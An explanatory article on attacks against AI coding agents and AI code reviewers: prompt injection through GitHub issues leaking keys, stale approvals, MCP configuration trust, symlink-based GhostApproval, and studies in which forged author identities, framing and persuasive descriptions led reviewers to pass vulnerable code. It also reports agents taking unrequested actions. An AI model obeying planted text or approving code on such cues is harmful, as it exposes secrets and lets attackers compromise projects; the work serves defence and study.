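The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. Without either, a team using an old version may never learn that it needs to update. The article argues that prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into the usual system because the weakness lies partly in the model's behaviour. Teams still need the warning, though, because they can update or change their settings.

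### Secrets within the agent's reach

Microsoft's June 2026 report describes a protection that covered one of Claude's tools but not another. The action could remove secrets from the environment of the shell commands Claude ran. Claude's file-reading tool lacked this protection because it ran inside the main program, where the key for the model was still available.

Microsoft's researchers planted an instruction in a test job and got Claude to read the key. Claude then gave out the key in a slightly altered form, which GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognize. The researchers reported the problem on April 29, and on May 5 Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive system files in Claude Code 2.1.128.

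The test job accepted requests from people without write access, so the test doesn't show that a correct requester check can fail. Microsoft set it up this way because the action automatically turns on the protection for shell commands in jobs that such people can start. By that description, a job that only maintainers can start doesn't get the protection automatically. Owen could still use that job to investigate Lena's issue, and the danger depends on whose text the job reads as well as on who can start it.

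Novee Security presented a broader test at the Black Hat conference on August 5. Using an account with no privileges, Novee opened an issue and got code to run on the machines behind Anthropic's and Google's own agent repositories, according to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026). On OpenAI's repository, the same method took over the agent's next scheduled run. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* adds that the vendors shipped similar default settings, so their customers could have the same weakness.

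A stranger could trigger the first run in these tests, and a stricter check on who requested it might have prevented this. OpenAI's scheduled run is harder to protect this way because its requester, the person who created the schedule, is legitimate. The run would pass the check even if a stranger had influenced what the agent was about to read.

This time, the flaws in Anthropic's and Google's tools both received CVE numbers. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists Claude Code versions before 2.1.163 and Gemini CLI versions before 0.39.1 as affected. Claude Code sent the data out through a website that Anthropic had approved in advance. A list of permitted destinations therefore has to exclude any site where an outsider could retrieve what the agent sends, even a reputable one.

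### How can an open project still serve strangers?

RyotaK recommends against letting people without write access start Claude's action. Anthropic's documentation accepts this for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK's advice is safer, but newcomers then have to wait for a maintainer, and a maintainer who starts the agent on every new issue still gives it all the text strangers submit.

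Microsoft recommends a rule that doesn't depend on the requester. No job should combine all three of the following:

- reading text from people the project doesn't trust;
- access to secrets or sensitive systems;
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

Guan argues that agents need both to hold secrets and to read untrusted text to do their work, and that these requirements conflict. That is true within a single job, but Owen's team could split the work into two jobs.

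A labelling job could run for anyone. The agent would read Lena's issue and choose from a fixed list of labels, without a shell or web access. A proxy would hold the key for the model, and a small ordinary program would apply the label. If Lena's text misled the agent, it would choose the wrong label, but it would have almost no way to leak a key through a choice from a short list.

A repair job could change code, but only when somebody with write access asked for it. If the team also wants Dependabot to start the agent, it should approve that one app by its permanent ID, not every name ending in "[bot]". Owen should describe the fault in his own words where he can, to keep Lena's exact text away from the more powerful agent. He may still need to include her error log, so the repair job shouldn't hold any secrets it doesn't need.

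The two jobs must be properly separate. Cline's sorting job couldn't edit code, but it could reach the release job through the cache they shared. A permission can also be broader than it sounds. According to RyotaK, a job that has permission to write to issues so that it can add labels can also edit or delete other people's issues.

Giving tokens fewer permissions limits the damage if the separation fails. The awesome-go job only checked the quality of contributions, yet its token could change code and merge pull requests. With a read-only token, the attacker could still have run code on the temporary machine, but couldn't have used the token to change the project. Khan also advised Cline to publish nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that a token stolen from the nightly job couldn't publish an ordinary release.

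Replies and code fixes are harder, because a useful answer to Lena can't come from a fixed list. The agent can write a draft and a maintainer can decide whether to publish it. The team also has to keep the job's logs and summaries private, because a secret in a public log is exposed even if the maintainer rejects the draft.

Human review has its own weaknesses. Microsoft found an attempted attack in which an issue disguised as a feature request led a project's agent to propose a documentation change with hidden code. If a maintainer had merged it, the code could have stolen login details from visitors to the site. Because the proposal came from the project's own bot, a busy maintainer might have examined it less closely than a stranger's proposal. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of a larger project.

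A maintainer therefore needs to see the raw text of a draft and know that a stranger's issue prompted it. A small project may not have time to check every draft this closely. Such a project would do better to let the agent apply labels automatically and answer fewer issues than to have someone approve fifty replies a day without reading them.

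## What goes wrong when permission outlasts the facts behind it?

When a maintainer approves a draft, the approval covers only the text they read. If somebody edits the draft before the project publishes it, readers get a version that nobody approved. Checking the approver's identity won't reveal the problem, because the right person did approve the earlier version.

### The parts of a grant

Zhou and Zhang define a grant as the part of a user's authority that an agent receives for a task, under stated conditions. An approval, in their terms, is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. Six parts describe either one:

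grant = (who, action, object, version, for whom, until when)

For example, Owen might allow the repair agent to fix the export code in *app*, starting from this morning's version, on his behalf, until 16:00. The grant is stale if any one of these six parts changes.

| Part | What Owen allowed | A change that makes the grant stale |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The repair agent | Another agent takes over the job |
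| Action | Repairing the export button | The agent finishes the repair and starts tidying other code |
| Object | The export code in *app* | The file's name now leads to a different file |
| Version | This morning's code | Somebody pushes a new commit |
| For whom | Owen | Owen leaves the team |
| Until when | 16:00 | The time passes |

An expiry time solves the problem in the last row. For the other rows, a person or a program has to notice that something has changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that addresses the problem in the second row, which its designers call lingering authority. PORTICO gives the agent a separate token for each subtask and withdraws the token when the subtask ends.

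Outdated permissions cause harm because software often checks permission at one time and acts at another. Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". In an ordinary program it may last a fraction of a second, but an agent can wait in a queue, read for twenty minutes, change its plan and hand part of the work to another agent before it acts. A check at 15:00 can't show whether the agent should still have permission when it writes at 15:20.

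### An issue edited after the check

The "[bot]" flaw let an unauthorized account start Claude's GitHub action. In RyotaK's second finding, an authorized user made the initial request.

Suppose Owen opens an issue and mentions Claude in it. The action confirms that Owen has write access, starts a job that fetches the issue's text, and treats whatever text the job finds as his request, even if it has changed since the check. A stranger can't normally edit Owen's issue, but RyotaK showed that a stranger could obtain a token from the issue-sorting job, which anyone could start, and use it to edit other people's issues. The altered text would then reach a second job that offered a way to gain write access to the code.

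Anthropic's fix, which makes the action ignore later edits, has only a minor drawback. If Owen corrects a typo ten seconds after posting, he may have to ask again.

The fix works only if the action correctly determines when the request happened. In August 2026, Jha reported in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the action could get this time wrong. Jha works for CodeAnt AI, which sells security testing.

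Some teams start the action by putting a label on an issue. The action correctly checked the account that had added the label. To set the job's cutoff time, though, it used the newest event with the same label in the issue's history, whoever had caused it. Someone with GitHub's "triage" role, which lets people manage labels and write comments but not change code, could therefore move the cutoff even though they couldn't start the job.

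In Jha's example, a maintainer adds the label at 10:01, and the action should exclude a comment posted at 10:02. If the same label is added again at 10:03, the action uses 10:03 as the cutoff and treats the comment as part of what the maintainer authorized.

Jha tested this with simulated GitHub responses and a local stand-in for the model. The maintainer's task was to copy an approval value from the discussion into a file. The software committed and pushed the value from the late comment when the cutoff moved, but no file appeared when the cutoff stayed fixed. The test shows that the software let the comment through, but it doesn't show how a live model would treat every such comment. The comment contained only a value, with no instructions, so even a model that always refused planted instructions would have copied it.

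Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10. Its severity is limited because an attacker needs a role on the project, a suitable workflow and good timing. By August 24, Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version. Jha mainly recommends taking the time from the same event that passed the permission check, and stopping the job if the action can't identify that event.

### New commits after an approval

Hanna approves the export fix at 14:00. At 14:20 a test fails, and the agent pushes another commit to the same pull request, which now contains code she has not seen.

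GitHub has an optional setting for this, "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed". If Owen's team turns it on, a commit that changes the code removes Hanna's approval, and somebody has to approve the pull request again before it can merge. With the setting off, her approval still counts towards the required number, so the 14:20 commit can merge even though she didn't review it.

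The setting creates more reviewing work, and agents add to it because they can push a new commit after every comment or failed test. Hanna can have to review a pull request again because of one corrected spelling mistake. She can limit her review to what changed since her last one, but a small change can alter what the surrounding code does. It is better to have the agent finish its work and run the tests before anyone reviews it than to leave the setting off.

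Dismissing an approval protects the merge, but teams also approve code for other purposes. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws, describes a workflow that runs a stranger's code only after a maintainer adds the label "safe to test". The example has two mistakes. The workflow runs again whenever the pull request changes, but the label stays in place, so the stranger can get a harmless version labelled and then replace it. The workflow also fetches the code by branch name, which gives it whatever is newest on the branch, so the code can change even between the labelling and the first run.

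A Git commit ID is a better reference because Git computes it from the commit's contents, so any change produces a different ID. If the maintainer approves a specific commit ID and the workflow fetches that commit, a later push can't change what runs. The maintainer then has to approve each new version by hand, which is reasonable for a stranger's code.

### A folder that Owen trusted months ago

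When Owen first opens a project in Claude Code, it asks whether he trusts the folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves his answer for that directory. The project may contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers. For a server that runs on Owen's computer, the file includes the command to start it.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), by Kev Breen, describes an attack that relies on a maintainer having trusted a folder months earlier. The maintainer switches the folder to the branch of a stranger's pull request to review it, and the branch contains a new configuration file. When he opens Claude Code, it immediately runs the command in that file with his permissions, before he has typed anything or signed in. The documentation says new MCP servers require trust verification, but Breen saw no second prompt.

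Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a closely related case, in which a server keeps the name the user approved while its command changes. Mindgard, which researches AI security, found this behavior in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. It reported all three cases in February 2026, and the three companies declined to treat the behavior as a flaw.

Anthropic told Breen that Claude Code was working as designed. Trust in a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches. The trust prompt is therefore not meant to stop attacks from a malicious branch. Anthropic compared this to Workspace Trust in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which doesn't ask again after such a change either. It also told Mindgard that users should rely on pull requests and code review. OpenAI's concern was that people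 who see too many prompts stop reading them.

Mindgard answers that Owen can't tell from the prompt that he is trusting every future contributor, including a contractor who joins in July. It also argues that these files rarely change, so most people would see almost no extra prompts. Cursor fixed an equivalent flaw in 2025, thirteen days after researchers disclosed it. According to the VS Code documentation that Mindgard quotes, users have to confirm their trust when they add an MCP server or change its configuration. That weakens Anthropic's comparison, because VS Code has a second check for this kind of file.

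Anthropic has a good point about ordinary work. If Owen pulls his colleagues' latest changes and runs the tests, he is running code he hasn't read, and a prompt about configuration files won't change that. But the argument fails in Breen's case, because the maintainer opened the branch to review it, and code review can't protect him from a command that runs before the review begins.

Breen and Mindgard propose the same remedy. When Owen trusts the folder, Claude Code would store a hash, a short fingerprint, of each file that can make it run something. At every start, it would compute the hashes again and, if one differed, show him the change and wait for a new decision. Breen concedes that an attacker with access to the computer could replace the stored hashes too, and that some users would approve the change without reading it.

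Codex already does this for hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in a session. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that Codex hashes each hook's exact definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. Company-managed hooks are exempt. The hash does not include the script that a hook calls, so the script can change without changing the hash. In Datadog's tests, an MCP server in the project's configuration also started without this second review.

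A security researcher writing as felixbillieres points out a similar gap in commands that download a package when they run. The package's publisher can release a malicious version without anyone changing the project. The configuration file's hash would stay the same unless the file named an exact version and the software checked it. Covering everything a command loads would close the gap, but Owen would then see a prompt after many routine updates, so OpenAI's objection would apply again.

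Datadog Security Labs recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no sensitive credentials. This is more dependable for strangers' branches than another prompt. A harmful command can still run there, but there is little of value to steal. The environment takes longer to set up, and a maintainer who reviews ten small pull requests in an evening may not bother.

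Anthropic has adopted a stricter rule in at least one place. A user can give a settings file to Claude Code's remote-control feature, and if that file changes, no new session starts until the user restarts the feature (Anthropic, 2026, changelog for November 9).

### GhostApproval, where the name led to another file

An approval can also fail to match the action taken, even when nothing has changed since the person gave it. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, describes how a malicious project could get six coding tools to change a file outside the project. Three of the tools asked the user first, but the request named a different file from the one they would change. Wiz sells security software, including a product that detects this attack.

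The cause was the symbolic link, a file name that leads to a different file, possibly outside the project. Wiz built a project in which an ordinary-looking settings file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, such as the list of who may log in remotely. The project's instructions told the agent to edit the settings file. The tools followed the link without first asking the user about the file it led to. Two let the user object only after the damage had happened, and one never asked.

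| Tool | When the user could object | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | After the write, with an "Undo" button | Fixed it in May 2026 |
| Augment | Never | Acknowledged the report |
| Claude Code | Before the write, but the prompt showed only the link's name | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | Before the write, but the screen showed only the link's name | Fixed it in version 3.0 |
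| Google Antigravity | Before the write, but the prompt showed only the link's name | Fixed it in May 2026 |
| Windsurf | After the write | Acknowledged the report |

Anthropic argued that this, too, lay outside its threat model, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory at the start of the session and had then approved the edit itself. On this view, a user who gives both approvals is responsible for the result, even if the project is malicious.

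Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. The prompt named `project_settings.json`, so the user couldn't know they were approving a change to something else. In Wiz's test, the model's reasoning had identified the file as a link, but the prompt didn't include this. Wiz calls this a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim to have the final answer. It adds that most vendors chose to fix the problem, though its table shows fixes from only three of the six.

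The reply is convincing because the user in this case made a decision about a named file, and the software applied it to a file they had never seen. Anthropic's argument about trusted folders at least rests on a decision the user made about the folder.

The history of Claude Code's behaviour is less clear. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow links and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic told Wiz on July 7 that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. That conflicts with Wiz's account, which lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code.

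Wiz recommends that agents find the real file before asking for approval, warn the user clearly if it is outside the project, and never write to it before the user agrees. These steps would burden users little, since most edits stay inside the project and would trigger no extra warning. On October 30, Anthropic also added an option that makes Claude's file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working directories. That would stop a GhostApproval attack only if the option checks where a link leads, not just its name.

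### Owen loses access at minute 10

The token that Owen's company issued for the repair agent names both Owen and the agent and expires at 16:00. Suppose the server issued it at 15:00, and at 15:10 Owen moves to another department and loses his access to *app*.

If the code host looks up Owen's current access at every request, as it should, the agent's next request fails. But many services check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired. In that case the agent can continue to change *app* until 16:00, 50 minutes after Owen lost the right to do so himself. To end its access sooner, the company has to revoke the token, and the code host has to learn of it:

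remaining access = the smaller of (time left on the token) and (time until the service learns of the revocation)

If a removal happens ten minutes after a one-hour token is issued, the agent keeps its access for two more minutes if notice of the removal takes two minutes to arrive, or for 50 if it never arrives. With a 24-hour token, the same removal could leave the agent with access for another 23 hours and 50 minutes.

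At 16:00, the agent's software can use a refresh token to ask for another hour of access. If the authorization server checks Owen's status, it refuses and the access ends. If it checks only the refresh token, the agent gets another hour and can keep renewing. GitHub's six-month limit covers only unused refresh tokens, so an agent that renews its access every day would never reach it. Removing Owen therefore has to cancel the refresh token as well as the current access token.

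If an agent instead uses its own GitHub app, removing Owen has no effect on the app's one-hour token, because the token contains no reference to him. The app is also still authorized to request a new token at any time. The operator's software therefore has to check Owen's access again before each change and stop his unfinished tasks when he leaves.

Revocation also has to reach every agent that received part of the job. If Owen's agent gave a sub-agent a separate token, cancelling the agent's token may leave the sub-agent's working. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that address this. MiniScope cancels the session tokens that depend on a permission the user has withdrawn. VERA records who delegated to whom, and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains. If Owen and Mei use the same agent, Mei's work can continue after Owen leaves. But the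 software also has to record which task belongs to whom, or Owen's unfinished job could continue under Mei's authority.

These systems need an up-to-date record of every handover, and each service has to check it or receive notices from it. If the record is unavailable, the service must either stop all the agents or let them work on old information. Information that is a few minutes old may be acceptable for reading documentation, but publishing a release should wait until the record is available again.

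Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already sent. Suppose the agent sends npm a request to publish a release at 15:09, and the connection then fails. Revoking its access at 15:10 prevents a second attempt, but the team still has to check npm to see whether the first one succeeded. Revocation also can't recall code the agent has sent outside the company, and any copy the agent saved needs separate controls.

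### Does an earlier "yes" still count?

People also give permission in conversation. The agent asks, "Shall I merge the fix?" and Owen answers, "Yes." An hour later the agent has rewritten half of the fix. Owen's answer is still in the text the model reads, with no version or expiry time attached, and the model may take it as permission to merge the new code.

It is still an open question how often agents make this mistake. Rashidi cites a measurement in which coding agents took harmless actions that nobody had requested in up to 17.1% of cases under realistic prompting, but it doesn't separate agents that misread an old approval from those that had none. Zhou and Zhang list testing agents under changing grants as an open challenge. A useful experiment would have a person approve one action, then change a single part of the grant, such as the version or the requester, and count how often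 the agent acts without asking again.

Owen's team can avoid the problem without the result. The software can store his "yes" outside the conversation, with the commit ID he saw and an expiry time, and check that record against the code when the agent tries to merge. If the model then misreads the conversation, it doesn't gain any permission.

### Checking again without asking again

The most direct fix is to check every part of the grant at the moment of action. The check and the action have to happen as one step, because if the software confirms the commit ID and merges a second later, somebody could push a new commit in between.

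The same applies to permissions that allow an action only once. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the single purchase for one sub-agent before either acts. If that sub-agent gets no answer from the shop, it should repeat the request with the same identifier so that the shop can recognize the duplicate. But an agent may change its plan after a failure and send a request that looks new.

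These checks take computing time and engineering work, but the greater danger is that developers turn each one into a question for Owen. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of agent misuse, which found that people often had to choose between unrestricted access to their files and constant requests for approval. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, shows what constant requests can lead to. The user had told Cursor to allow certain tools, including some from a server that offered about 30, but it asked again at every call. This was a software fault rather than a deliberate policy, but the only setting that let the user work was "Run Everything", which removed the protection entirely.

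Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold, and grouping the operations that carry out a single decision. Software can check hashes, account IDs and expiry times a hundred times an hour without involving anyone. It should interrupt Owen only when a check fails, and show him which one.

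## Does the claimed author change an AI reviewer's verdict on the same code?

Software can confirm that Hanna approved a particular commit, but it can't tell whether she judged the code well. The same is true of an AI reviewer, an agent that comments on a pull request or recommends accepting or rejecting it. If two pull requests to *app* contain identical code, one under Owen's name and one under Lena's, a sound reviewer would find the same flaws in both. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that some models don't. The author's reputation had a large effect on the open models in these tests and a small or inconsistent effect on the commercial models. Other text submitted with the code influenced both kinds of model more than reputation did.

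### A rule to approve famous developers

In April 2026, the security company Manifold Security got a reviewer built on Claude to approve harmful code. According to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, the researchers gave a commit the name and email address of a trusted developer, which Git lets anyone do. The reviewer did not independently check the code. The team's workflow included an instruction to auto-approve requests from "recognized industry legends".

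That instruction is enough to explain the result, so the result doesn't show that the AI reviewer is biased. A short script with a list of famous names would also have approved the change. The rule was bad because even a respected developer can make a mistake. The workflow also applied it to the unverified name on the commit instead of the account that opened the pull request.

Neither fault shows whether Claude judges code more leniently when it comes with a famous name. To find out, a researcher has to drop the rule, submit the same code under different names and compare the verdicts. SC Media describes no such comparison, but it reports Manifold's view that forged credentials can fool AI models consistently, whereas a human reviewer might question an unusual change. However, few of the contributors Zhang and colleagues interviewed knew about such forgeries, so human reviewers may not do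 much better.

Teams don't have to let an AI reviewer decide whether code can be merged. Anthropic's Code Review service always reports a neutral result, and a team that wants a merge rule based on its findings has to build one itself.

### The same code under two reputations

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, made the comparison that the Manifold case lacks. They asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, and changed only the text around the code. The material included 435 C and C++ functions with known flaws, the repaired version of each, and 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python samples (1,242 Java and 970 Python).

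In one test, the researchers told the model that the code came from either a newly hired junior developer or the team's principal security engineer, who had previously worked at Project Zero, Google's well-known group of vulnerability researchers. In another, they described the author as either a long-time contributor known for making the software faster or a newcomer whose earlier contribution had been rejected as inefficient. An author's reputation for efficiency has nothing to do with security, so if it changes the verdict, the model is showing a halo effect, in which a good impression of an author influences the judgement of their work.

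Shahriar and colleagues tested two other influences, framing and anchoring, in the same way. Framing is the way a task is presented. For example, they told the model in some prompts that recognizing safe code prevents delays, and in others that a missed flaw could lead to a security breach. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier judgement, which they tested by telling the model that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable.

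Their main measure starts from recall, the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags. They compare recall under an alarming description, such as the junior developer, with recall under a reassuring one, such as the security engineer. They then divide the size of that gap by the model's recall under a neutral request:

susceptibility = |recall with alarming text − recall with reassuring text| / neutral recall

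Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 vulnerable samples when given no author, 63 when the claimed author is a junior developer and 51 when the claimed author is a security engineer. The gap between the two claimed authors is 12 percentage points, and the susceptibility is that gap divided by the no-author rate, 12/60, or 20%.

Susceptibility to the claimed author averaged 18.4%, compared with 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for an earlier verdict. The author figure compares a good reputation with a bad one and ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that becomes stricter with famous authors also raises the average. It also combines models that hardly reacted with models that reacted strongly. It therefore does not mean that a famous name hides 18.4% of flaws.

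### Which models reacted to the author?

The table gives the results for C and C++ in percentage points. A positive number means the model flagged more code when the author had the weaker reputation.

| Model | Flaws found: junior developer minus security engineer | False alarms: junior developer minus security engineer | Flaws found: newcomer minus long-time contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 12.6 | 20.9 |
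| LLaMA 3.3 | 17.6 | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

The five open models (the first five in the table) all found more flaws under the weaker reputation. LLaMA 3.3 changed most, by 46 points, in response to a reputation for efficiency. Among the commercial models, only GPT (−4.4) and Gemini (3.8) showed a statistically significant difference in the flaws found. Across all three languages, the open models were about six times as susceptible to the claimed author as the commercial ones.

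If real changes resemble the test functions, Mistral's 23.5-point gap means that it would miss about 24 more of every 100 vulnerable changes under the security engineer's name than under the junior developer's. About 18 of those 24 are missed because the engineer's name lowers detection below the neutral level, and the other six because the junior developer's name raises it above that level.

The problem is hard to notice because most changes a team receives aren't vulnerable. If Owen's team reviewed 1,000 changes and ten contained a flaw, Mistral would miss two or three more flaws under one name than under the other. It would also raise about 250 fewer false alarms among the other 990, if it treated ordinary code like the repaired functions in the test. The team would probably notice the drop in false alarms and be pleased with it.

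The claimed author sometimes changed what GPT and Claude found, in both directions. GPT found 23 flaws only when the code was attributed to the security engineer and five only when it was attributed to the junior developer. For Claude, the numbers were 15 and 12. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that Claude does respond to the claimed author, but that the effects in the two directions almost cancel out.

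The 27 changed verdicts may be too few to support that conclusion, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When the researchers repeated the C and C++ tests on a smaller sample, neither Claude nor GPT showed a statistically significant gap between these two authors. Both gaps also changed direction when the models ran at their least random setting. Claude's reversal in Java is harder to attribute to chance, because Claude found significantly more flaws under the engineer's name, by almost ten percentage points. Shahriar and colleagues have no explanation for the reversals.

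These results make the approval rule an even more likely explanation for the Manifold case, because without such a rule, crediting the code to an impressive author didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.6 more lenient overall. The comparison isn't exact, since Shahriar and colleagues described the author's job in a sentence, while Manifold used a real developer's name.

The claimed author also mattered more for flaws that take following what the program does to find, such as a division by zero, than for flaws with a recognizable pattern in the code. The average gap was 17.0 points for the first kind, which a tired human reviewer is also likely to miss, and 8.6 points for the second.

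### More alarms without better detection

Shahriar and colleagues found that changing the context made the models more or less willing to flag code, but no better at telling flawed code from sound code. When a change raised the share of flaws found by one point, it also raised the rate of false alarms on the repaired functions by 0.99 points on average.

Between 49% and 55% of flags were correct throughout the author tests. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The models could barely distinguish a flawed function from its repaired version. This limits what the experiment can show about good reviewers, which might have firmer reasons for their verdicts and be harder to sway. The smaller effect on easily recognized flaws supports this possibility.

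Some apparent successes were also lucky. GPT labeled nine vulnerable functions safe under both the neutral request and the junior developer's name, but flagged them under the security engineer's name. It identified the real flaw in only two, was partly right about two more and wrong about the other five. In one case, duplicate names in the input could crash the program, but GPT reported a memory error that didn't exist. This still counted as a correct detection in the experiment. Hanna would look for the memory error, find nothing and might approve the change.

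One could object that the models were sensible to look more closely at a junior developer's code, since it may contain more mistakes. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look shouldn't produce more false alarms, and that a respected author's name shouldn't make a model miss flaws it can find when no author is named. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reviewer who is still unsure after reading the code has good reason to flag it more readily when the risk is higher, and doing so will both catch more flaws and cause more false alarms.

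But the objection depends on the claimed author being the real one. Even if senior engineers write safer code on average, that average doesn't apply to an attacker who chose a senior engineer's name to look safe. A team that wants to review newcomers' code more strictly can require a second reviewer for changes from their accounts, without giving the model any names.

### The effect of instructions and earlier verdicts

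All eight models reacted to framing in the direction the researchers expected. Telling them that safe code should pass without delay reduced recall on the C and C++ functions by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral request. The warning about a breach hardly changed recall. In another test, asking the models to identify violations of secure-coding guidelines raised recall by 16 points, while asking them to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered it by 3.5. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that these are different tasks, so that test measures more than the effect of framing.

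Owen's team writes its reviewer's instructions, so it can test whether "look for violations" works better than "check compliance", as long as it also counts the extra false alarms. An outsider can't change those instructions, but can put a remark about avoiding delays in the description of their pull request.

Telling the models about an earlier verdict had less uniform effects. Claude found 28 percentage points more flaws when told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when told it had marked the code safe. The gap fell to 10 points when Claude was told only that the code had or hadn't passed its checks. GPT found 9 points fewer flaws when told the code had been marked vulnerable than when told it had been marked safe. Mistral also found fewer flaws in code marked vulnerable, but it found more when told the code hadn't passed its checks than when told it had. A model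 has some reason to take a genuine scanner result into account, but an attacker may have written the "result" in a commit message.

### What does the 97% figure cover?

Shahriar and colleagues also built a simulated AI reviewer that received the code together with its metadata, the information that accompanies a change. This is realistic because the open-source review tool PR-Agent sends the model the title, branch name and description in the same message as the code, and the commercial tool CodeRabbit also uses titles and descriptions.

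The simulated attacker had permission to submit commits and could forge their author. The researchers combined a well-known maintainer's identity with a title and branch name that suggested routine security work, a remark about avoiding delays, and a list of checks the code had supposedly passed. They took the flaws each model had found when it saw no metadata and counted how many it called safe when these details were added.

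| Model | Author, title and branch | All misleading metadata | With a general warning | With a specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 23% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 22% | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 15% | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4% | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 16% | 21% | 25% |
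| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 45% | 27% | 6% |

The "up to 97%" in the paper's summary is the result for one model, LLaMA 3.3, with all the misleading metadata at once. When given the forged identity, with its title and branch name, that model missed 22% of the flaws it had found earlier.

Claude's 23% in the same column may be compatible with the earlier test, in which the author's reputation made almost no overall difference, because the attack changed the title and branch name as well as the author. The measure also counts only flaws that went from found to missed, and compares them with a run that had no metadata. Some borderline verdicts might have changed on a second run anyway, or with any metadata. A run with plain, truthful metadata would have shown how many. Claude also missed fewer flaws when it saw all the misleading text together, which Shahriar and colleagues attribute to the cues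 diluting one another.

The two defences were warnings in the reviewer's instructions. The general one told the model to ignore metadata, while the specific one named the fields and warned that the person submitting the code might have written them. The specific warning worked fairly well for GPT and Gemini, but LLaMA 4 still missed 88% of the flaws it had previously found, and Claude did worse with either warning than with none. Teams therefore can't assume that a warning that protects one model will protect another.

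### Persuasive descriptions against real review tools

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when someone describes a harmful change persuasively. The study didn't use forged author names, so its results concern the explanation that comes with the code, not the author's identity.

They first ran 14,910 queries, asking six models to judge each of 497 files under five different wordings. Of the files, 247 contained a known flaw and 250 were repaired versions. The most reassuring wording, a statement that a specific kind of flaw was absent, reduced GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97% to 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 97% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 96% to 89%, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

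The high starting rates make the models look better than they were. Under neutral wording, Opus 4.5 also flagged 88% of the repaired files. When it flagged a vulnerable file, it identified the actual flaw only 54% of the time. The researchers examined 240 of the six models' flags on repaired files and found that 75% were false alarms, while the rest pointed to other, genuine defects.

The second part of the study used private copies of 20 open-source projects that rely on Claude Code or CodeRabbit for reviews. The researchers prepared 33 pull requests, each undoing the fix for a known vulnerability. When the pull requests had only a bare description, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The three that CodeRabbit let through exposed a bug in its review process, which the researchers reported to the company.

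Adding stock phrases to the pull requests didn't help the attacker. The phrases invoked an expert's authority, declared the change correct or misstated its purpose. In 264 tests, they turned only one rejection into an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. The phrases sometimes made the reviewer suspicious. In one review, Claude Code counted a claim of expertise against the change, remarking that real security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in code comments. Such claims of expertise are the closest the study comes to testing an author's reputation.

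Detailed arguments about the code were much more effective. The researchers had a language model write a justification for each change, and 15 of the 33 pull requests passed at the first attempt. For the rest, the model revised its argument up to ten times in response to the reviewer's objections, which brought the total to 32. Four of those had already passed with a bare description, so persuasion accounts for the other 28. The one pull request that never passed contained a command that runs text as code, and CodeRabbit objected to it every time.

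One of the successful changes removed a check from Strapi, a system for managing website content. The check prevented users from searching data they weren't authorized to see. The change's description included a mathematical "proof" that the change could only reduce what a user saw. The proof assumed that the system would enforce each user's permissions in every search, but the deleted code was responsible for that enforcement. Claude Code didn't test the assumption against the code and gave the change 10 out of 10 for security.

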